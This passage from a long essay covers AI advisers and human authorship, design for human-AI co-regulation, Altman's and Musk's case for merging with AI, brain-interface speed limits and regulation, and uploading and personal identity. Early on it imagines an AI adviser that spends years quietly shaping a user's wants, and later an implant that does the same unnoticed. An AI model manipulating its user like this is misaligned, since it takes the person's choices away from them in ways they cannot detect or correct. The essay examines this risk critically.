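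A trusted adviser does this too, and people do not usually think they lose their authorship by listening to one. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her illness. The doctor could abuse this position, but a patient who defers to get well is still pursuing her own goal. She can get a second opinion, and the profession can discipline a doctor who misleads her.

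The hardest case is an AI adviser that also shapes what a person wants. Suppose a woman asks her AI which of two jobs to take. It recommends the one with shorter hours because she has always put her family first, and she agrees. Now suppose the AI has instead spent ten years praising ambitious people to her, choosing her reading and introducing her to colleagues who work every weekend. She sincerely wants the demanding job, and the AI recommends it. In both cases the advice fits her values, so comparing her choice with her present values would reveal nothing wrong in either.

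Influence on someone's wants cannot by itself take away their authorship, because parents, teachers and friends all have it. It matters whether the woman could find out how the AI had influenced her and change course if she objected. Her later approval is weak evidence of authorship, since a sufficiently skilled adviser could produce that too. She would need some source of judgement that the AI did not control, such as friends who used different advisers or long periods without an adviser. If everyone she knew relied on the same AI, she might have no such source, because their judgements could become alike, as the essays did in the writing experiments.

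### Designing against the slide

Gutoreva and colleagues argue that good design can keep a partnership from becoming absorption. They regard a person and an AI as a single thinking system and want each to constrain the other, which they call cognitive co-regulation. The division of labour is much like Licklider's, with people responsible for goals, values and interpretation. They think the danger comes from delegating without structure. They want systems to justify their recommendations, indicate uncertainty, show where information came from and make sources easy to compare. When the stakes are high, the system should prompt the user to check. Users should also be able to see what the AI is paying attention to, because it influences them by selecting what they see before they deliberate.

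They admit that nobody has directly validated the framework, and their proposed measurements illustrate the difficulty. One is the mutual information between a person's decisions and the AI's, which measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other. But mutual information is the same in both directions, so it would be just as high for an AI that had learned to serve its user as for a user who had learned to obey the AI. An experiment could distinguish the two cases by randomly varying the AI's suggestions to see whether the user's judgements followed, and then changing the user's stated aims to see whether the AI followed.

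Co-regulation would also require considerable effort from users, who would have to read reasons when they wanted an answer, check claims that were nearly always right, and sometimes do a task themselves to stay able to judge it. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that systems built to reduce effort may take away the effort people need in order to develop, which they call the comfort–growth paradox. The ratings in Anthropic's data suggest that many users would choose comfort. A company that made its assistant more demanding could lose those users to competitors, unless regulators or professional bodies set the same requirements for everyone, as aviation authorities do when they require pilots to practise flying by hand.

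An AI that withheld an easy answer for the user's own good would be deciding what the user ought to value, which is one of the things co-regulation is meant to prevent. Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on users' long-term well-being as well as their immediate satisfaction, and having assistants check in with users from time to time. People could also set their own limits in advance, for instance by asking an assistant to make them attempt certain decisions before it helps. That would respect their authorship better than a limit imposed by the company, but it would help only those who saw the danger before they got used to easy answers.

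Even where co-regulation worked, it would protect people's thinking but not change their bargaining power. It would also weaken as machines learned to do the human part. People would still be the authority on what they want, but that authority could constrain the machine only if their wants didn't come from the machine.

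## The argument for merging with AI in order to keep up

If people lose influence because machines think faster and better, they could try to catch up by merging with the machines. Altman and Musk have both argued for this, though for different reasons.

Altman made his case in *The Merge*, a blog post from December 2017. He thought superhuman AI was certain to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and machines should become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, humanity might be only the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. Altman thought a merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. *The “Merge”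 With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that a year before the post, he told *The New Yorker* he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud.

Musk was more concerned with speed. In February 2017 he said that merging was "mostly about bandwidth", meaning the speed of the connection between a person's brain and their digital self (Fortune, 2017). He said that computers communicate at "a trillion bits per second", while a person typing manages about 10 (CNBC Africa). In a 2024 interview, he said that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for people to finish a sentence, and that talking to them would be "like talking to a tree" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes his comparison with the other primates, which humans outsmarted and pushed into small habitats and zoos.

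Altman's argument has a gap, because linking two minds does not give them the same aims. People already belong to one species and can talk to one another, yet they still fight wars. His evidence that the merge had begun also weakens his case, because it is closer to gradual absorption than to keeping up. He said that people take instructions from their phones and that feeds determine how they feel, and he admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist.

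Musk's argument is easier to test. It makes four claims:

1. People who do not merge will fall far behind AI.
2. People who fall far behind will lose their say in what happens.
3. A merged person would keep pace.
4. People could merge before they had lost their say.

The argument also assumes that the merged person would still be the person who chose to merge, which is a separate problem. By late 2026 the claim that people will fall behind needed little defence. The claim that they would then lose their say is less certain, since voters keep their votes even though economists know more than they do. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, those votes may stop having any influence once institutions no longer need people. The other two claims are much more doubtful.

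### Ten bits a second

Musk's figure for typing is close to one that Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, later proposed for nearly everything people do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they measured behaviour in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. They counted only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist hits, and ignored others, such as how hard the typist hits it.

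A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Finger speed might be what limits typing, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, for example, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits.

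| Activity | Information and time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Speaking clearly | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |

The memory figures come from record holders. At 10 bits a second, a person awake for 16 hours processes 576,000 bits, or about 72 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photograph. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister do not know why so little of this information affects behaviour.

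The figure depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites one estimate that speech carries about 39 bits a second, counting its sounds, and another of about 13, counting its words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that raises a more basic objection. They think the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

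Zheng and Meister had considered unconscious processing and thought it added little. For instance, kittens raised among vertical stripes develop a visual cortex adapted to them, but learning the narrower range of angles requires only about three bits. This example is a better reply to an objection about learning than to one about movement. Still, the objection gives little support to Musk's argument. Using the brain's fast motor control might let a person operate several robot arms at once, but following a superintelligence's reasoning requires deliberate thought.

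Musk's comparison also exaggerates the gap, because his figure of a trillion includes every bit a computer sends, even those irrelevant to the task. By Zheng and Meister's method, an AI that wrote 100 words a second would produce about 500 bits a second, only 50 times the typist's rate. That is still a large lead, and a company could run millions of copies of the AI.

Musk expected implants to close the gap, and in the 2024 interview he suggested that they might reach a million bits per second within five years. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why a faster device need not make its user faster. A device's recording capacity grows with the number of electrodes, but software can extract only a smaller amount of information about the brain's state from the recording. The user can recognise and confirm only part of that information as something they mean. An implant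 might detect a word its user is about to say, another they have just read, and a third they have decided to keep to themselves. More electrodes would detect more such words, but the user would still have to choose among them.

Jiang accepts that better interfaces can bring gains, especially by bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors. The measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain. But speedcubers spend about as much time studying the cube as turning it. If fingers and tongues were the main obstacle, studying it should be much faster. Meister told Scientific American that a brain link would let Musk communicate with a computer no faster than a telephone would.

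Musk conceded that a faster link would probably make people more verbose, because having to fit a thought into a few words forces them to decide what is essential.

### A slow part in a fast machine

Suppose an AI could finish a project in an hour but had to stop 1,000 times for its human partner to approve a step. If each approval took 30 seconds, the project would take 9 hours and 20 minutes. An AI ten times faster would still take 8 hours and 26 minutes with the approvals, but only six minutes without them. The faster the AI, the more a competitor gains by leaving the human out. The experiments on human-AI teams suggest the approvals might not improve the work.

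A person could avoid slowing the machine by setting its goals and leaving the computing to it. Musk suggested in 2024 that humans might serve as a "source of will". He pointed out that the cortex, which thinks and plans, spends much of its effort trying to satisfy appetites such as hunger and lust, which he associates with the much less intelligent limbic system. Computers could be a third layer that serves both.

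Ten bits a second is enough for setting goals, since choosing one option out of a million takes 20 bits, or about two seconds. People who need only set goals can therefore do it by talking, without merging. If they must take part in the computing, no link to an unaltered brain seems likely to make them fast enough. Musk's analogy also omits the reason the cortex serves the appetites, which is that evolution built the two together. An AI would serve human wishes only if its makers had built it to, however fast the connection.

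*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, argues that one of the main reasons to build them is that people cannot state their goals fully in words. Pugnet wants AI to learn human intentions and values directly from brain signals, instead of inferring them from what people write and do. This would be an advantage over speech if the signals showed what people valued, but they may show only what people react to. Jiang notes that software might identify an emotion or preference before the person has accepted it as their own. For example, an AI would serve a man who is trying to stop gambling badly if it took his excitement at the sight of a casino as an instruction.

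More radical kinds of merging might keep pace. An upload that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would handle 10,000 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's measure. Another approach is to keep adding artificial parts to a living brain. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) favours adding to the brain over replacing parts of it as a way to counter AI's progress, because additions are less constrained by the brain's limits. The combined system could keep up with other AIs, but only because the added parts would do nearly all the thinking, as in Kurzweil's forecast.

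### Could merging come in time?

The best-known implants were still medical experiments in late 2026. Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, had more than 30 participants by November, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. US regulators had just allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which companies use to support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis, may be eligible.

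On 28 January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. *The Merge*, Vance's profile for LIFE, describes how a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex so that he could move a cursor by thinking. In a test of clicking squares on a grid, he reached about 8 bits a second, although Musk said only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working. Musk said this speed was twice the previous record.

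Other implants turn attempted speech into text. In 2023 a team at Stanford decoded a paralysed woman's speech at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. A year later, a team at the University of California, Davis, got about 97 per cent of words right at roughly 32 words a minute. By Zheng and Meister's conversion, these speeds are about 5 and 3 bits a second. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, says such implants are approaching the speed of natural conversation. They greatly benefit people who cannot speak, but they restore an ordinary ability without exceeding it.

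Sending information into the brain is less advanced. Neuralink's Blindsight is meant to let blind people see points of light by stimulating the visual cortex with signals from a camera. On 3 December 2026, Musk said the first human implant was coming soon (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). Transferring knowledge or skills would be much harder than producing points of light. Jiang argues that nobody could simply load a pianist's skill into another brain, because it depends on the player's own hands, hearing and years of correcting mistakes.

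Merge Labs, one of two newer companies that want to avoid electrodes in the brain, hopes to connect with neurons through molecules. Altman co-founded it in a personal capacity, and the other founders include three neurotechnology researchers. OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 2026) that it was joining the company's first funding round, which raised $250 million according to Built In's *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*. OpenAI expects AI to interpret what users intend from "limited and noisy signals". If so, some of the extra speed would come from the AI guessing what the user meant, as predictive text does on a phone, and users would have to notice when it guessed wrong.

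Kurzweil joined the other company, Subsense, in September 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026). The Rundown AI's *Ray Kurzweil joins Subsense’s push for a brain interface* describes his role as an adviser. Subsense is developing nanoparticles that a person would take in through the nose and a wearable device that would use them to read and stimulate neurons. It had raised $27 million and had not yet tested the system in people. It aimed to start clinical pilots between 2027 and 2029, which leaves little time to meet Kurzweil's prediction that the neocortex will be connected to the cloud in the 2030s.

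Uploading is further off. The largest brain that researchers have simulated from a complete map of its own wiring is probably still the fruit fly's. Their map, published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons, and they used it to run a much simplified model of the brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many. In 2025 another team simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, on a supercomputer. They built it from general data on mouse brains, so it did not reproduce any particular mouse, whereas an upload would have to reproduce a particular person.

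Musk's standard implies that healthy people should wait. He said in 2024 that Neuralink might consider enhancing healthy people once thousands of people had used its implants for years with minimal risk. He also hoped the implants would let paralysed users communicate faster than other people, but there would be thousands of these users at first, not billions.

AI might speed all of this up. A superintelligence could perhaps take a month to design an interface that would take human engineers fifty years. But the keep-up argument requires people to merge while they still have a say, and once a superintelligence exists, they would be relying on it to build the interface and to let them use it on fair terms. Pugnet warns that humanity has only a brief period in which it can still set the terms of its integration with AI, and thinks that controlling AI from outside can work for the next few years.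 Neuralink could need much of that time to find out whether its implant is safe enough to sell to people with paralysis.

### Who would merge, and on whose machines?

Torres, a philosopher, asks who would own the computers that ran uploaded minds and who would be allowed to merge. Torres answers that the technology billionaires would keep the opportunity for themselves. That is a guess about their motives, and companies often prefer to sell to everyone. Musk has said he wants the opposite, a "democratization of intelligence".

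Access could be very unequal even if nobody wanted it to be. The first people to merge successfully could use their advantage to gain more before others caught up. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) raises the concern that the first upload might quickly become superintelligent, so much would depend on whose brain it was. Such an upload could be as dangerous to the rest of humanity as an uncontrolled AI. Access might remain unequal even if everyone could afford the device. *AI AS IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) points out that people differ in how well an interface can read their brain activity.

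Whoever owned the machinery would also have power over those who had merged. A company could raise the price of the artificial part of someone's memory, change how it worked or turn it off. People who rent software can switch to another supplier, but someone who had come to think with the software might not be able to judge whether to switch. An upload would be even worse off because it would have no body to go back to. Its owner could pause, copy or slow it down, possibly without its knowledge.

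Some people would prefer not to merge. Erler and Müller expect pressure to accept invasive devices mainly in the armed forces, where members have to obey orders, and think it less relevant to civilian life for the foreseeable future, but they set aside most scenarios involving superintelligence. If the keep-up argument is right, ordinary competition would put pressure on civilians too. A law firm whose lawyers had merged would win cases against one whose lawyers had not, and soon no firm would hire a lawyer without an implant. All lawyers would then have undergone brain surgery without gaining an advantage over one another.

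If people must merge with AI to keep their say, it is harder to claim that they would choose it freely. Patients also agree under pressure when they accept an operation to save their lives, but their surgeons did not cause the disease, whereas Altman and Musk both lead companies that build the AI people would have to keep up with. This does not refute their argument, but it does mean that they could do something about the threat besides selling protection from it, and that a fair choice would have to include a tolerable life without an implant.

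### What the law protects

Some governments have begun to protect people's brains from unwanted intrusion. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a US company, to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They warned employers against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity and advised against non-medical use by children.

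An interface that reads and stimulates the brain could influence a decision within milliseconds, before the user was aware of making it. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that ordinary privacy law may do little to prevent this because it deals mainly with who sees the data. They propose that AI that interprets brain signals should have the same legal duties as doctors and lawyers: to act in the user's interests, to do so competently, and to keep what it learns confidential. The law imposes these duties on professionals because clients can't easily check their work, and an implant's interpretation of brain signals is even harder for users to check.

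They also want engineers to build the duties into the technology through a "guardian model" and suitable training, with outside oversight. They stress that current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts without the user's cooperation, so lawmakers have some time to act. Loyalty would be the hardest duty to enforce. An implant that had slowly changed what its user wanted might leave the user satisfied, with no reason to complain and no evidence like the letters and bank transfers that a dishonest lawyer leaves. Regulators would need to see the system's records and compare its users with similar people who did not have it.

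These measures would make merging safer, but they would not give anyone access to an interface, and they would do little for people who had no real choice because of competition. They also depend on courts and regulators that can still make powerful AI companies obey. If those institutions survive, they might also protect the votes, property and income of people who never merge, which would reduce the need to merge.

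### Not building what one would have to join

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that people don't have to compete with superintelligence, because they could decide not to build it. He defines artificial general intelligence as a system that acts on its own, can do many kinds of task, and is highly competent at them. He thinks a system that combines all three properties at or above the level of the best humans could replace people entirely. He wants governments to prevent that combination and encourage "Tool AI", meaning systems that might be extremely capable but in which at least one of the three properties is missing or limited. For example, such a system could design drugs better than any chemist without being able to run a company.

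Governments would require developers to account for the computing power they use, and would set hard caps on how much can go into training and running AI. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through the few companies that make the specialised chips. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability. The most dangerous systems would need strong guarantees of safety before release. Aguirre leaves open the possibility of building more powerful systems later, if humanity as a whole decides to and knows how to do it safely.

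Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped", because science eventually achieves whatever physics allows. Aguirre replies that people have held back from some things they could do, citing the engineering of human beings and restrictions on nuclear weapons. Those precedents are mixed, since several countries built nuclear weapons anyway, but they show that governments can slow a technology. A delay of several decades would matter a great deal to the people living through it.

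Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* objects that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and looks to merging people with machines instead. Caps on large data centres would not require governments to watch ordinary people. But as developers find ways to train capable systems with less computing power, the caps would have to tighten and cover more computers, so the objection would grow stronger. Imposing limits is also harder now than when Aguirre proposed them in March 2025, because AI systems are much more capable and companies earn a great deal from them.

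The difficulty of getting governments to cooperate also counts against merging. Altman himself wrote that a successful merge would need worldwide coordination and that this "doesn't happen quickly". People would have to agree on who could merge, on what terms and under whose control, and to do so before AI outpaced them. Slower AI development would give them more time to agree and engineers more time to build a worthwhile interface. Anyone who hopes to merge therefore has a reason to support limits like Aguirre's, at least until merging is possible.

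## Whether a person survives merging with a machine

The argument for merging in order to keep up assumes that whoever comes out of the process is the person who went in. If someone else comes out, the person who chose to merge has gained nothing and may have died.

Two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing. Two new copies of a novel have the same words on every page, but someone who burns one still has the other. Philosophers use the term "numerical identity" for being the same thing, as distinct from being alike. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Likeness is therefore not enough for survival. It isn't necessary either, because a woman of seventy may have little in common with the child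 she once was and still be the same person.

People sometimes say that a friend is "not the same person" after a religious conversion or a brain injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, this remark assumes that the friend still exists and has changed. The question of survival is whether the friend still exists.

### Four accounts of a person

Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century think that people survive through psychological continuity. On this view, a future being is you if it inherits your memories, beliefs, intentions and character in the right way, which usually means that your present mental states help cause its later ones. The links can be indirect. A man of eighty may remember nothing of being ten, but he remembers being forty, when he still remembered being ten.

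Many transhumanists hold a view that the philosopher Susan Schneider calls patternism, which says that a person is the pattern of computation a brain carries out. In a Nautilus excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, she quotes Kurzweil, who compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, which lasts for years while the water changes every moment. As Schneider states the view, anyone with the same pattern as you is you.

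The philosopher Eric Olson thinks people are animals. A human animal begins as an embryo and may end its life in a coma, so on his account a person can exist without memories or thoughts. Schneider discusses a related view, brain-based materialism, which holds that thought depends on the living brain and cannot move to anything else.

A person may also be whoever has the experiences, whatever those experiences contain. *Personal identity* (Schechtman, 2017) mentions accounts of this kind that place identity in the continuation of "bare sentience". In a case Bernard Williams described in 1970, a man who learns that he will be tortured tomorrow is not reassured to hear that his captors will erase his memories first. The case gives the idea some appeal, although Williams used it to argue that people go where their bodies go.

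Philosophers' views on whether a person survives being copied correlate strongly with their theories of personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that asked about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Of those who favoured a psychological account of identity, 67 per cent thought the traveller would survive and 22 per cent thought the traveller would die. Among those who favoured a biological account, the figures were 12 and 70 per cent.

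### Five ways to merge

Moravec's robot surgeon would replace the brain gradually while the patient stayed conscious, and the old body would eventually die. Chalmers describes how this might work one neuron at a time. A tiny device attaches to a neuron, learns to imitate its behavior, and takes its place, perhaps sending the processing to a computer by radio. Other devices do the same until no neurons remain.

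Scanning would be more abrupt. Technicians might freeze a brain, slice it, record the structure of each layer and load the result into a computer. A better scanner could record the brain without harming it, and the original person would go home while the upload started its own life.

Greg Egan imagined a slower method in his short story *Learning to Be Me* (1990). Every child has a small computer, called a jewel, inside the skull. The jewel receives the same signals as the brain, and a program corrects it whenever its responses differ. Once the two match, the owner gives the jewel control of the body and has a surgeon remove the brain. Shortly before the narrator's operation, the correcting program fails, the two minds begin to think differently, and the narrator discovers that he is the jewel. The surgeon destroys the brain and the jewel takes over the body without anyone else noticing.

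Finally, the minds of two people, or of a person and an AI, might join into a single stream of thought.

| Case | Psychological continuity | Pattern | Living organism | Conscious subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-by-neuron replacement | Survives | Survives | Dies with the body | Survives if experience never lapses |
| Scan that destroys the brain | Survives if there is only one upload | Survives | Dies | Disputed |
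| Upload made while the original lives | Two equal candidates | Both are the person, which is impossible | Survives as the original | Probably survives as the original |
| Jewel takes over | Doubtful, since two minds were running | Survives | Disputed, since the body lives on without its brain | Dies if the jewel was a second subject |
| Two minds join | Each continues in part | Neither, unless its pattern stays intact | Both survive while their bodies do | Unknown |

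The jewel and Chalmers's devices both learn by imitation, but they take over at different times, which may determine whether the person survives. Each of Chalmers's devices replaces its neuron as soon as it is ready, so there is only ever one complete mind, whereas the jewel becomes a complete mind while the brain is still working. If the jewel is conscious, two people have shared a skull for years and the operation kills one of them. An AI assistant that had spent decades learning to give exactly its owner's answers would be in the same position as the jewel, and its owner would have no reason to expect to wake up as the assistant.

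### Schneider's argument

Schneider, who calls herself a transhumanist, argues that merging with AI may be a form of suicide. In the *Nautilus* excerpt, she begins with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to upload his mind to an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but he climbs out of the scanner in his old one, still dying, and the android now has his memories and legal identity.

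Her reasoning has seven steps:

1. If keeping a pattern were enough for survival, anyone with Jake's pattern would be Jake.
2. A scanner can give an android Jake's pattern while Jake is still alive.
3. The man and the android would then both be Jake.
4. They are two, and one person cannot be two.
5. Keeping the pattern is therefore not enough.
6. Survival also requires something else, perhaps an unbroken path through space and time, which an upload does not have.
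7. Radical enhancement may change a person so much that even the pattern is lost.

The argument is convincing as far as the fifth step. If the man and the android are both Jake, then the man is the android, but one could be on the Moon while the other is on Earth. The sixth step is less secure, because other additions to the pattern would also solve the problem, such as a requirement that nobody else has the same pattern. Requiring an unbroken path through space would also not rule out gradual replacement, since a brain whose parts are replaced one by one never jumps from place to place.

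Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a shop that sells a package called Merge, which enhances a customer's mental functions and moves them all to the cloud over five years. A buyer needs to know which properties they cannot lose without ceasing to exist, because knowingly giving one up would be "tantamount to suicide". If people are their brains, a customer who kept replacing tissue would eventually have too little brain left to survive. Schneider calls this "brain drain" in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with John Horgan. If survival depends on psychological continuity, a large enough change to memory or personality could break that continuity.

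Turner and Schneider also reject the idea that a person is a kind of software. They argue that a program is abstract, like an equation, and has no place or date, but people exist in time and make things happen. This is a good objection to the claim that someone is a program. It is weaker against the claim that someone is a program running on a particular machine, since a running program has a place and a date and can make things happen. On that view, though, a person who moved to a second machine would need some connection to the first beyond running the same code. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, considers whether uploaded people would be patterns, computers, souls or simulated objects, or whether there would be no selves at all, and finds problems with every answer.

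Turner and Schneider do not claim to know which account of the person is right, so they recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements explain the dispute to customers, much as genetic counsellors talk to patients before a test. Their main practical advice is to add to the brain without replacing any of it. An implant that worked alongside intact tissue would leave the organism and the brain in place, and could also be designed to preserve memories and character.

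This is sensible advice for the implants people could get soon, but it gives less protection as the additions grow. If Kurzweil is right that the artificial parts will eventually do more than 99.9 per cent of the thinking, the brain could stay healthy and still have almost no influence on what the combined system did. Turner and Schneider accept that a very radical addition might end a person even if it destroyed no tissue.

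Unlike simple psychological continuity, the narrative view holds that people must make their memories into a story of their lives. A lifelog, such as one made by a camera worn round the neck and software that edits its pictures, could help someone with failing memory stay connected with their past. On the narrative view it might also do harm, because the software's edits would shape the story in place of the person. An implant that stored and interpreted memories would raise the same problem, and it would be much harder to notice.

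### Does it matter how fast the change is?

Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is the safest kind, and is reasonably confident that people would survive it. He imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain every month with circuits that work in exactly the same way. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, and if he survives each one, he survives all hundred. Anyone who thinks he dies has to say which operation killed him, and if the steps were smaller, would have to claim that replacing a single neuron can kill. Chalmers adds that if the man stays conscious throughout, there is one unbroken stream of experience, which he regards as very strong evidence that one person has lived through it.

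He is less sure about scanning. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that people survive either all the methods or none, because replacing a brain over hours seems no worse than replacing it over years, and the same reasoning applies to shorter and shorter times until the whole brain changes at once. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing a brain would take about 1,000 days. If people survived that but not instant replacement, there would have to be some speed at which the slightest increase turned survival into death. Wiley and Koene conclude that people could survive every method. But someone certain that scanning kills could use the same argument to conclude that gradual replacement kills too.

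Weber argues in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that a thing can survive having all its parts replaced gradually, but not all at once. If a garage replaces a car's worn parts over the years, its owner still has the same car, but if it replaces every part overnight, the owner has a new one. Weber thinks speed matters because it affects how far a thing's earlier states cause its later ones, which philosophers call immanent causation. In gradual replacement, the old parts keep working with the new ones and help determine what they do, whereas sudden replacement leaves no old parts to do this. For the same reason, a sculptor who perfectly reassembled the dust of a crumbled Michelangelo statue would have made a replica rather than brought back the original.

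This explains why slow and fast replacement might differ even if speed itself doesn't matter. There are still borderline cases, because immanent causation comes in degrees and Weber still needs to say how much is enough. Chalmers also warns against relying on analogies with cars and ships. How we choose to use words may partly determine whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship, but it doesn't seem to affect whether someone will wake up tomorrow.

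### Copies and continuers

Defenders of psychological continuity usually deal with copying by adding a rule against branching. You survive as an upload if it is the only one, but if the technicians make two, neither is you. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, objects that the rule is arbitrary, because making a second upload does nothing to the first. The rule also has an absurd consequence when the original lives. If Martians were now scanning Olson's brain and creating a person from the data, two people would be continuous with him, so he would cease to exist in the middle of a sentence and someone else with his body and memories would finish it.

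Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, from 1981, avoids that result. A person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided it is close enough and has no equal rival. Jake is therefore the man in his original body if it survives the scan, and the android if it doesn't. This gives the answers many people want, but it makes Jake's survival as the android depend on what happens to somebody else. If the technicians forgot to destroy the old body, the android would be someone new, even though nothing about it would be different.

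Olson also imagines two societies that have the same scan of the late philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants only a replica to question, because it does not want to distress the real man, but the Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. If uploading can move a person into a computer, it is hard to see what would make one result Wittgenstein and the other a replica.

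Supporters of branching identity accept that one person can continue as several. Michael Cerullo, a psychiatrist, defended this view in *Uploading and Branching Identity* (2015). Wiley argues in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (2023) that an upload has as good a claim to the earlier stream of experience as the person who gets up from the scanner. On this view, the upload and the original both continue the earlier person, but they become separate people as soon as they diverge, and ending either would be a death.

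The view is consistent only if a person can continue as someone without being numerically identical to them. It also offers little comfort to the man in *Mindscan* who gets up from the scanner. Before the scan, he could truthfully have said that he would continue as a healthy android, but afterwards he is the branch with the tumour.

### Whether identity is what matters

Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that numerical identity is not what people should care about. His main example is fission. People have survived with half a brain, so suppose surgeons could move one half of yours to a new body and destroy the other. If psychological continuity is enough, you would survive. Now suppose they move each half to a different body, and both patients wake up with your memories and character. You cannot be both, and nothing makes you one rather than the other, so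 you are neither. Yet your relation to each patient is as good as it would have been if the other half had been destroyed. Parfit concluded that this outcome cannot be as bad as death, and that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, whether or not the result is you.

Schneider may be right that the android is not Jake, but if Parfit is right, Jake could still have nearly everything worth wanting in survival. Parfit accepted that, on his view, someone about to die should regard having a replica live on as about as good as ordinary survival. He admitted that he found this hard to believe, and most people in Jake's position would probably find it harder.

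Fusion, in which two people become one, is closer to what most proposals for merging involve. The resulting person cannot be identical to both, since they were different people. If one loved solitude and the other hated it, the resulting person cannot keep both attitudes. Parfit inferred that what matters in survival can come in degrees. Two similar people who fused might each keep most of what they cared about. A person who fused with a superintelligence might contribute very little to the result, and whether the result is still that person would matter less than how much of them remains in it.

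Parfit made a related point with a thought experiment he called the combined spectrum. Surgeons replace some proportion of your cells with cells that match those of Greta Garbo at thirty, changing your mind and body together. If they replace only a few cells, you obviously survive, but if they replace all of them, nothing of you remains and the result is a replica of Garbo. Parfit thought that no single cell could make the difference, and that in the middle cases the question of whether you survived has no answer, because once you knew exactly which of your features remained, there would be nothing more to find out.

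The spectrum gives a reason to distrust arguments from small steps. If a series of harmless changes always added up to a harmless change, the Garbo replica would be you. Chalmers can reply that his replacement parts keep the mind exactly as it was, so no changes to it accumulate. That reply works for replacement but not for enhancement, which is meant to change the mind. He thinks someone could survive even a complete overhaul of their mental architecture if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before. But by that reasoning, a person could survive a slow enough transformation into Garbo.

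Parfit's view also creates a difficulty for people who want to become posthuman. According to *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism*, transhumanists can adopt a revised view of identity, on which they could survive as posthumans, but then they have to explain why anyone should want to. If they keep the intuitive view, on which survival plainly matters, they have to explain how it could be possible. They might also give up personal survival as their reason for becoming posthuman and look for another. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, likewise asks whether uploading might serve people's interests just as well even if it could not move them to a computer.

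### Would there be any experience?

An upload might be conscious but be a different person from the original. It might also have a person's whole pattern but no experiences, in which case that person would have little reason to want an upload, even on Parfit's view.

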